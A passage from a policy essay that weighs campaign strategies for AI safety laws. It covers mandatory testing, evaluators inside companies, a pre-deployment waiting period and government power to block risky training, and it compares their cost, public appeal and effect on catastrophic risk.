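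Mandatory testing applies most directly to advanced AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that requiring companies to publish their safety practices is no longer enough. The accompanying framework would let the government block or delay deployment of dangerous models.

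Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. If a company produced a new generation every six months, the wait could lengthen that cycle by a third to a half, or less if the company could do other useful research in the meantime.

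Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies are asking for rules that suit them. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic already has a large safety staff and can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. A leading company may also benefit if a waiting period stops a rival from overtaking it.

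Some details count against the charge. The size thresholds in the June framework would exempt small developers, and a delay for the strongest models would often apply to Anthropic itself. Anthropic (2026) also writes that complying with a federal law shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability under state law. But good clauses in a company's proposal may not make it into the bill. Advocates can support the policy without trusting the company, as long as the government chooses the tests and the evaluators can publish bad results without the developer's permission.

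The table compares these demands. The ratings for risk assume competent enforcement.

| Demand | Cost | Public appeal | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off on routine decisions | High in total, spread over many organizations | High and easy to explain | Very small |
| Human approval of major training runs | Mostly delay for a few developers | Probably high, but voters can't easily see violations | Potentially large if reviewers have good evidence and can refuse |
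| Institutional oversight | Moderate, mostly evidence and review before use | Little tested | Small for government algorithms, larger for advanced AI |
| Accountable executives | Low until something goes wrong | Probably high, since voters want companies to answer for harm | Modest |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Moderate, for developers and a skilled agency | Majorities in favor, depending on the question | Potentially large, but limited by what the tests can detect |
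| Evaluators inside AI companies | Low in money, but companies must share secrets | Little tested | Useful mainly if evaluators can alert someone who can act |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Delay for a few developers | Little tested | Modest by itself, larger if outsiders use the time for testing |

Human control has a smaller popularity advantage over testing than its supporters might expect. In the University of Maryland's survey, government tests for AI programs that make significant decisions were about as popular as a treaty against weapons that fire without a human command. Keeping humans in control may still make a better campaign slogan than testing the models.

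Human approval of training runs also overlaps with the policies it competes with. Outside testing gives the approvers evidence, and a waiting period gives them time to read it. A law that lets officials block a run, and delays it until they have examined the tests, is a human-in-the-loop mandate even if it isn't called one. Campaigns for human approval and for testing therefore compete for advocates' time much less than campaigns on advanced AI and on routine decisions do.

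### Three ways to campaign

Advocates could campaign for broad mandates across ordinary life. Among people who work on AI risk, Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain of Convergence Analysis come closest to supporting this, though they would let AI take over solitary tasks. Unions and consumer groups press for individual laws of this kind, usually for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

The best reason to campaign for broad mandates is that people may not be able to regain their influence over institutions once AI has replaced them throughout the economy. Broad mandates also affect people's daily lives, so voters can notice when a company breaks one and demand enforcement. But the opposition is also broad, with the Chamber of Commerce alone representing more than three million businesses. And an AI safety group that spends two years on hiring rules may find that the strongest models have changed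 greatly in the meantime.

Another strategy is to seek a few mandates for decisions that could be catastrophic. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes several, such as an off-switch and independent review before development. Some people in the industry hold a similar view. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, for example, wants human oversight of recursive self-improvement. Giving governments the power to block risky training would be one way to provide it.

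These mandates do best on the six tests. They affect few companies, which makes them cheaper to enforce but also means that few voters will ever come across them. A handful of wealthy developers would have a strong interest in the wording, with no union or patients' group to oppose them. Reviewers might also approve a dangerous model because nobody knows how to recognize one. Supporters can answer that the power to stop a run would at least let a regulator demand better evidence instead of settling for what the company offers.

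The remaining strategy is to use the appeal of human control to help pass other safety laws. Team Human does this with its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* pledge, whose organizers want chip tracking and other measures to slow AI down. Similarly, the group Humans in Control signed the September letter to the Senate about safety standards. This strategy lets advocates back whichever policy reduces the danger most, and switch policies as the evidence changes, while keeping the same public message.

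Politicians may respond if the message comes with an electoral threat. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations. Such a threat works better when tied to a specific bill, because almost any candidate can promise to keep humans in control.

The strategy also risks misleading supporters. Someone who signs a petition for human control because an algorithm rejected their insurance claim may feel cheated to learn that they have supported chip tracking. Organizers can reduce this risk by explaining the connection when they ask for the signature. A legislator might also exploit the ambiguity of "human control" by passing a weak hiring law and declaring that humans are now in control. A group can make this harder by publishing the clauses it considers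 essential before negotiations begin and saying that it will oppose a bill without them.
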